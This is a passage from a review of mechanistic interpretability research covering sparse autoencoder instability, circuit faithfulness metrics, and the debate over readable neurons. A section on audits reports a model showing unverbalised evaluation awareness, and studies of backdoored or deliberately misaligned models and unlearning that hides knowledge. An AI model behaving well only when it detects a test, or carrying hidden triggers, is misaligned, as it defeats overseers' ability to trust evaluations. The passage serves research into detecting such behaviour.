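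This mixing improves the score researchers usually check. In a larger artificial example, the true L0 was 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Anyone using the standard test, which compares dictionaries at equal sparsity, would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Real models have no known true L0, so the evidence there is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and used a few latents at a time to classify text in over 100 tasks. Accuracy peaked at an L0 of about 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. As a warning sign that needs no labelled data, they also propose the average similarity between pairs of latents, which rises when latents share mixed-in features. This similarity was lowest at the true L0 in the artificial data, but in one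 Gemma layer it hardly changed over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out very low settings than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests no single setting suits them all.

However, Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK dictionaries with a higher L0 repeat less well across seeds. In Pythia 70M, the stable share of latents was 64% at an L0 of 64, 56% at 128, and 3% at 256. At 256, only a fifth of the latents were in regular use, and about 16% of those were stable. The residual stream of Pythia 70M has just 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 256 is far more extreme there than 200 is in Gemma. Still, the L0 with the least mixing may not be the one with the most repeatable latents.

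### Random networks as controls

If a method finds convincing features in an untrained network, its results on trained networks need other supporting evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs' reconstructions and the automatic descriptions of their latents scored about as well as they did for trained models.

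One likely reason is that a random network still receives real text, and its activations carry information about which token is present. A latent that responds to one word can have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing about that word. The result shows that a high average score for descriptions is not evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, but it doesn't show that latents in trained models are meaningless. This objection applies less to interventions. When researchers swapped Texas latents for California ones and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", they changed a learned behaviour, which a random network does not have.

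Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their stability measure distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When they repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of similarity thresholds, although descriptions could still score highly. Repeatability across seeds is thus a useful extra check, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a latent, since an SAE could reliably find a pattern in the activations that no later part of the model uses.

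### New inputs and new models

Substitutes that look faithful can also fail on text unlike the text researchers used to build them. The altered GPT-2 XL that broke down on a few unusual files is an extreme case. The simplified bracket and code models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* failed more subtly. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified the vectors that attention heads compare, either by keeping only the directions in which they varied most or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. Both methods use a sample of familiar data to choose what to keep, so they can discard a direction that hardly varies in that sample, even though the network may need it when brackets nest more deeply than in the sample. Testing the substitute on more text of the same kind would not reveal the loss.

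Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results. They could not examine Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Under their definition, a latent represents a concept only if it is reliably active when the concept is in the input and changing the latent changes the part the concept plays in the output. Anthropic had reported striking examples of such changes. Sonnet suggested walking when asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, but it suggested walking across the bridge when its latent for transit infrastructure was raised to five times its highest normal value.

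Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results, finding interpretable latents in Llama and steering the model with them. But steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Some latents activated in unexpected contexts, and latents for similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

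Researchers label latents by the text that activates them, often automatically, and then use steering to confirm the labels. The sensitivity of steering also weakens this check, because steering confirms much less if it works only at a strength and layer found by trial and error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 partly explains disappointing steering results, since steering with a latent that mixes features pushes the model towards combinations of features that never occur in its training.

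The Llama results show that the original Sonnet demonstrations don't automatically carry over to the tools most researchers can use. They don't refute the Sonnet results, because the models and dictionaries differ and the comparison assumes that similar models develop similar features.

### Circuits that change with the test

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores, both correct, depending on how researchers switch off everything outside it. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by a margin of 4. The circuit contributes 3, and a head outside it adds 1 on every prompt. Fixing that head's output at its average leaves the margin at 4, so the circuit scores 100% for faithfulness. Setting the output to zero lowers the margin to 3, so the circuit scores 75%.

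Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined choices like this for published circuits, including the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers can ablate whole parts of a model or only the connections between them, and can replace a value with zero, an average or the value from another prompt. Faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to these choices, many of which look like minor technical details. Miller and colleagues conclude that a score partly reflects the researcher's method. The 87% score for the "Mary and John" circuit is therefore meaningful only for the particular averages that the original team used.

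Automatic searches for circuits are another source of instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a popular search method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. They resampled and reworded the prompts, changed the settings and added noise, and the resulting circuits varied considerably. They recommend that researchers report this variation, as they would the error on any other estimate.

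A more basic problem is that several circuits can fit one behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed this in networks small enough to check every possible explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network did not help, because more than one algorithm fitted.

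The same problem has appeared in language models. Drori's repeated pruning runs produced many circuits that performed a pronoun task on familiar prompts but failed when both people had the same gender. Researchers could rule out these circuits with a stricter test, and can rule out still more with adversarially chosen ablations. In the logical networks, however, the competing circuits were all correct on every possible input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. Song and colleagues accept that incompatible explanations can coexist, but argue that researchers should still find out how stable their units are, since a circuit can't be more reliable than its latents.

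### What the complexity results prove

Even with an agreed test, finding the best circuit may be impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) possible subsets. Nobody can try them all, so finding the best one requires a shortcut, which may not always exist.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied problems such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces an MLP's behaviour. They proved that many of these problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so no algorithm can solve them quickly for every network unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Limiting the size of various parts of the network or circuit often does not help. Some of the problems remain hard even if the algorithm only has to guarantee an answer close to the best one.

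These worst-case proofs show that any fast algorithm would fail on some networks, but not that trained language models are among them. Training may produce networks with enough structure to make the search easier, just as practical software solves many scheduling problems that are hard in theory. The proofs also don't rule out an approximate search that usually finds a good circuit but offers no guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest goals that an algorithm can reach quickly.

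The proofs undermine any promise of a fast, general method that certifies the smallest or best circuit in an arbitrary network. A researcher who uses a fast search has to test the circuit it returns, and can't cite the search method as proof that no better circuit exists.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A dictionary that is incomplete and partly dependent on its seed might still be the best tool for a practical job. The natural competitor is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. From an activation x it computes

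score = w · x + b

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. A probe needs labels for the one concept of interest, but no dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues compared SAE latents with linear probes at identifying a token's first letter. For each letter they took the latent that best matched the probe's direction, and no Gemma Scope SAE did as well as the probes. Latents in very sparse dictionaries tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while those in less sparse dictionaries caught more cases but were wrong more often. Some of the missed cases are due to absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of the first-letter latent.

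Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which a good dictionary should help, such as very few examples, mislabelled examples, or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents beat ordinary methods on some datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods, then picking the most promising method each time, gave no consistent advantage.

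A team at Google DeepMind reported a similar negative result in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts, while classifiers limited to a few SAE latents did clearly worse on them. This result contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

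Part of the gap may come from poor training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's classification results were markedly worse at low L0, the range many public SAEs fall in. The comparison is also somewhat unfair by design, because a probe is trained on labels for the exact concept being tested, whereas an SAE has to learn that concept among thousands of others without labels.

SAEs have done better on tasks where nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts and looked for latents that predicted an outcome, such as how much attention a headline received. They then had a language model describe those latents in words. On real datasets, this produced roughly twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods based on language models,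 with far less computation. A probe could not do this, because someone has to name the concept first. The method also avoids most of the problems described above, because researchers can test each proposed pattern on new texts, and those tests are useful even if the SAE could have divided up the data differently.

### What compute, better training and averaging have reduced

Longer training seems to remove much of a dictionary's dependence on the seed, but not all of it. Lim and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same runs, counting only latents that matched in both of the other two seeds (stable) or in neither. The stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 for 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept growing ever more slowly.

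More varied data also helps, although the usual scores may not show it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the full-data ones on reconstruction. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent, the three smaller amounts of data recovered only 2%, 17% and 29% of the full-data latents for a variant of TopK, and 28%, 41% and 47% for ReLU SAEs. These figures should be compared with a baseline well below 100%, because two SAEs trained on the full data from different seeds would not match perfectly either. Still, a researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have an SAE whose latents were mostly still changing.

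Training on more data has not fixed absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less text often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens. In the replay experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, absorption rose with more varied data for two of three dictionary sizes. This fits the explanation that the training objective rewards absorption, in which case there is no reason to expect more training on the same objective to remove it. Using the extra compute for a larger dictionary makes the problem worse, since wider dictionaries absorb more and overlap less between seeds. Mixing caused by a low L0 is easier to fix, because researchers can raise L0.

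Combining several runs has worked well in one test. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of the original size from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. The further training pushed some latents back towards lower reappearance rates, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction. The compute required also grows with the number of runs, which is manageable for GPT-2 but a serious obstacle for dictionaries as large as GPT-4's.

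Averaging over more prompts can make a circuit's faithfulness score more stable and show how much it varies. Researchers still need other grounds for choosing an ablation method, or for choosing between two circuits that both reproduce the behaviour.

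## Studying large models without transforming them

Substitutes are unstable, which is a reason to study the original network instead, using the methods that worked on GPT-2. Doing so avoids reconstruction error and dictionaries that change with the random seed. But a large model has far more parts than GPT-2, and researchers built substitutes because most of those parts seemed uninterpretable.

### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

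*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested the older methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. The paper studied one step in answering multiple-choice questions: how Chinchilla finds the matching letter once it has the text of the correct answer.

Logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all carried over to Chinchilla, and the researchers used them to find a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the answer. Explaining those parts was harder than finding them. The researchers concentrated on a group they called "correct letter" heads. On ordinary questions, they could restrict a head's queries, keys and values to far fewer dimensions without losing performance. The queries and keys seemed, at least to some extent, to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third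 item".

Ordinary questions can't fully test this explanation. The third option is nearly always labelled C, so a head that detects the third item would behave identically to one that detects the letter C. Random labels separate the two, and the explanation was only partial on a broader set of questions that included them. The tools for locating a mechanism had scaled, but researchers had still not fully explained a single step of a simple task.

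*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used more than 130,000 human responses to measure how understandable 767 units from nine models were. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. None of the modern models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest architectures seemed harder to interpret.

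### The argument that neurons are already readable

Researchers first described many polysemantic neurons in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the network at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He claims that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing ones, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

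The best-known confusing neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In 2019, he and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in an unusual combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit whose structure suggests such storage.

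He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on architectural problems and weak tools. In a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he judges 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, not the mix of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, a single car neuron responded to many kinds of car that a larger version would separate.

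This fits the vision study's result that size alone makes little difference, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding that newer architectures seemed less interpretable. The two sources used different standards, since the vision study collected responses from many people, while the 99–100% figure comes from an informal essay by someone who has studied this network for years. Running the vision study's human test on the retrained models would be a useful check.

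Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity in language models is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

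His main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models can have large values of either sign, because each multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

Here x is the vector the layer reads, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is a function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The first factor works as a gate, and when it is open, the second factor determines the sign of the activation. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

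Earlier estimates were much lower. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The tools, the models and the definition of success have all changed, so we can't tell how much of the rise reflects cleaner neurons.

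### Ablating, describing and simulating neurons

The technical companion to the essay tests these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

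The team then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved, that is, by which earlier parts of the model drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. They did this because texts that look unrelated can activate a neuron for the same computational purpose. They call each group a *mode*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effects. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic, but says that these have few modes.

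AI research agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one. The team tested the descriptions in three main ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulator used the description to estimate the neuron's value on each token. The team ablated the neuron and put the simulated values in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that the test could have undone at best.
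- A model wrote new text from the description, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that estimates which tokens a vector promotes. One neuron promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it promotes the same name in both contexts.

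In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, as shown by moving outputs to other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts therefore seem to be spread across many neurons but still readable, rather than stored as arbitrary patterns over unrelated neurons.

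### What the figures leave out

Cammarata's 90% refers to poles, a neuron's positive and negative activations, so a neuron with one function at each pole counts as clean even if the two functions are unrelated. If the poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and most of those would have two functions in total. Researchers can still study neurons, but the 90% figure is a weaker claim than saying that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

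The result also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations a researcher examines. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so it looks specific to one subject if a researcher checks only its strongest activations. Cammarata acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that the share of neurons that respond to one thing also varies with depth and with what counts as "one thing". In small samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He regards a single score as a rough guide, and included one mainly because early reviewers felt lost without it.

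Calling two responses "related" is also a matter of judgement, because someone could connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps. Watching a neuron grow during training is better evidence, because it shows whether the offshoots developed from the original pattern. An independent group could also label neurons without knowing the theory. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, promises a labelling study of the 90% claim.

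Each weak activation matters less, but there are very many of them. If the model's loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058, slightly more than the gap Heimersheim considered significant when removing LayerNorm. The average could also hide larger effects on rare text. The SoLU experiments give another reason for caution, because the weak values of losing neurons still carried features that later layers could use.

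inneratom-ai took the 2.9% rise as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In all four dense families, meaning models without separate experts, the necessary share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
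|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect ten-word description, a complete list for one token would be almost three million words long. Most questions about a model don't require such a list, but supporting a claim that nothing harmful is going on inside it might require one.

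The same measurements suggest that Goodfire's model is unusually favourable. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the fraction kept to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the fraction needed to 12%, which is still smaller than any size of Gemma 3 needs.

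Routing may also make expert neurons look more selective. If the router sends mostly cooking text to one expert, its neurons will activate mainly on cooking text, even if they would respond to many other kinds of text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

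The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that activates on passages about baking bread, the description "cooking" would be much too broad, but it would still distinguish those passages from most random ones. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, such as the one for "don't stop", had the same weakness. An accuracy of 95% would also be too low to find rare events reliably. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage per thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag almost 50,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

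The simulation test is harder to pass because the simulated values must be right for each token and good enough for the rest of the network to use. It still leaves a quarter of the restorable damage unexplained, and it covers only strong activations. The text-writing test shows that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, but they may miss other things that do.

### From readable neurons to readable computations

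A researcher could know what each neuron does without knowing how the network reaches an answer, just as a reader could look up every word in a legal contract and still not follow it.

Circuits built from neurons can at least be small. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents do, and using them requires no dictionary training. About 100 neurons were enough for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. This supports the earlier finding that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". But the researchers chose the behaviour in advance, and subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour.

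Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched without choosing behaviours. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron at the final token by

|h × ∂ log p/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's favourite next token. The score estimates how much the neuron influenced that choice. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, connected neurons that appeared together unusually often, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups, which they call *communities*.

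They then tested each community on new prompts, over some or all of the layers it spans. Removing the community and removing all the MLP neurons in those layers each had to change the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Keeping only the community had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged (at most 0.2). In every test, they also kept a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts.

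One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. The six partly duplicate one another. Removing any one of them left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the full community, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. But in a community that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

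The thousands of communities that emerged explain a modest part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that worked across twelve or more layers. Most of the communities handled common phrases, suppressed particular words or did other work close to choosing a token. Retrieval and computation, the class closest to reasoning, made up 2.9% of the explained prompts in one classification. The communities in that classification cover at most 5.7% of all prompts, so retrieval and computation account for under 0.2% of the total.

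Small groups of neurons may explain a larger share of behaviour than Shilov and colleagues found. They looked only at the final token, so their method can't find a computation that starts at one word and finishes at another. They also placed each neuron in only one community at a time, and their results were sensitive to the prompts and the clustering settings. However, they removed all the other neurons in a set of layers together and did not let an adversary choose which to restore. Bushnaq, one of the team, had shown with "The princess lost" that a six-component circuit can pass the first kind of test but fail when an adversary chooses what to restore. The "an" community is therefore good evidence of a reusable group of neurons, but not of a complete mechanism.

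### The dispute over superposition

Some of the criticism appeared before these technical results. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems just as hard. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

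Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the news is not a full solution and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could be compatible, because someone could name the main job of most neurons and still understand very few of the computations they carry out together. Neither percentage has an agreed unit. The November papers partly answer Potts by replacing a hunch with experiments, but the results on communities suggest that most of the difficulty now lies in combinations of neurons.

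Nanda's reaction also reflects a different view of the field's purpose. His team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards safety problems on which it could measure progress directly. For that purpose, a more readable unit is useful only if it performs better on a task.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the prompts a researcher tests affect how interpretable a model appears. Much of the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and results on ordinary text don't necessarily extend to those. The post also notes that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures, although it expects at least some to carry over.

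In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream of a model near its capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that having it in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The stream also has a greater need for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 MLP neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. She also notes that adversarial parameter decomposition found fewer live MLP components than MLP neurons in the four-layer model. She would expect the opposite if the neurons held many more features than their number.

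This position explains more of the evidence than either extreme does. It allows for both readable neurons and the interference weights that made tables of connections between transcoder latents misleading. It does not explain everything, since Korznikov and colleagues observed superposition in a small dense MLP layer. But they had trained that layer to copy a larger one, so their result shows that neurons can pack features this way when a layer has to imitate a larger one, not that neurons in large language models usually do.

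If the residual stream is compressed, researchers who study neurons still need tools for interpreting the stream. A neuron's activation can be easy to describe even when its input vector is a mixture of thousands of contributions.

### Other tools that keep the original model

Linear probes are the simplest way to read the residual stream, but they show only that information is present. For example, a probe might detect a sentence's length perfectly in a model that never uses that length. Barez and colleagues trace the spread of probes to studies of grammar and meaning in the 2010s, and stress the need for care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

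Unlike a probe, the Jacobian lens needs no labels. Suppose J is the table of derivatives that gives the change in the final stream vector for each small change at an earlier layer. Adding a small vector v at the earlier layer then changes the final vector by about

Jv,

and multiplying this by the output matrix gives an estimate of which tokens v promotes. An older tool, the logit lens, skips J and applies the output matrix directly, as if later layers did nothing to v. The Jacobian version allows for the later layers, but only as a straight-line approximation, which could be poor for large changes or unusual text. It also expresses everything as tokens, so it is better suited to "John" than to an idea without a single word for it.

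Anthropic has also trained models to describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other receives only the description and reconstructs the activation from it. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, and could include details such as a user's probable occupation.

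This method leaves the original model in place, but it is still a learned intermediary, much like a sparse autoencoder that uses sentences instead of latents. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a pair of models could in principle learn wording that allows good reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The team therefore checked its main findings with other methods.

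### Use in audits

Those findings came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, in which the team used natural language autoencoders to help diagnose behaviours relevant to safety. They found cases of *unverbalised evaluation awareness*, in which the model's activations indicated that it took the situation for a test, but its written output gave no evidence of this. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the test.

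An audit like this can't show how much it missed, because nobody has a complete list of what a commercial model represents. Finding no suspicious descriptions is weak evidence that the model has no suspicious aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used a benchmark in which developers had deliberately misaligned a model and AI agents had to find out how. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The test has a known answer because the flaw was planted, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

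In a similar test on open-weight models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons before and after fine-tuning that gave the models hidden behaviours (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Some of the models had backdoors, which produce bad behaviour only when a trigger appears. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up traits from another model's apparently unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning had largely reused functions the neurons already had.

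They also examined "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it. These methods would have seemed successful on a benchmark score alone, so looking inside the model changed the safety conclusion.

Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. A trained classifier is therefore still the better choice for a known harm with good labels. Neurons are more attractive when nobody has labels yet, but the auditor needs the original model for comparison, which developers usually have and outsiders often don't.

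### What it costs

Avoiding a full substitute moves the cost from training to interpretation.

| Tool | What researchers train | Main remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Nothing | Describing and testing very many units |
| Linear probe | One direction per concept | Labelled examples |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing | Computing derivatives through the model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model | Writing and checking a text for each activation |
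| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary for each site and layer | Storing activations, describing latents |

Scoring neurons takes little compute, only one forward and one backward pass per prompt. If the ten million prompts that Shilov and colleagues used averaged 100 tokens, scoring would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of what Gemma Scope needed. Testing communities takes more compute. A community that spans twelve layers has 78 unbroken runs of layers to test, with three interventions each, so a single prompt can require 234 interventions.

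Running the largest models is expensive but feasible. Goodfire collected billions of activations from a trillion-parameter model overnight. Natural language autoencoders are harder to scale because they require training two copies of the model with reinforcement learning. For a frontier model, probably only the developer can afford this.

People could never have described all these neurons by hand. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each small circuit in their sparse models. If an AI agent took one minute per neuron, a single agent would need about 319 days for Llama-3.1-8B, and a thousand agents would need less than eight hours. This is a large part of why studying neurons looks more practical in 2026 than it did in 2023. But the same model has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and at one minute per pair, a thousand agents would need 200 years. Agents therefore still need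 methods such as community discovery to narrow the search.

Making descriptions easier to produce also means there are more of them to check. In Goodfire's study, agents wrote the descriptions and a judge model graded them, but two language models may miss the same errors. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated the labelling of single weights, the results depended heavily on the choice of language model. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability and discuss combining it with human analysis. Intervening on the original model is a more independent check than a second model's grade, because it tests whether the network's answer changes as the description predicts.

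## What the fragility implies for interpretability and safety

Few researchers dispute that learned feature dictionaries vary with the random seed, that interpretable substitutes for a model or its parts lose some of what the original does, or that a circuit's score depends on the test used. They disagree about whether to blame the networks, the tools, or the goal the field set itself. These explanations predict different results for larger models and better methods, so evidence can favour some over others.

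### Networks without a short description

The most pessimistic view is that large networks are too complicated to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce the behaviour together. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they suggest, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. Any explanation short enough to use must therefore leave out exceptions, and these are often the source of the risks.

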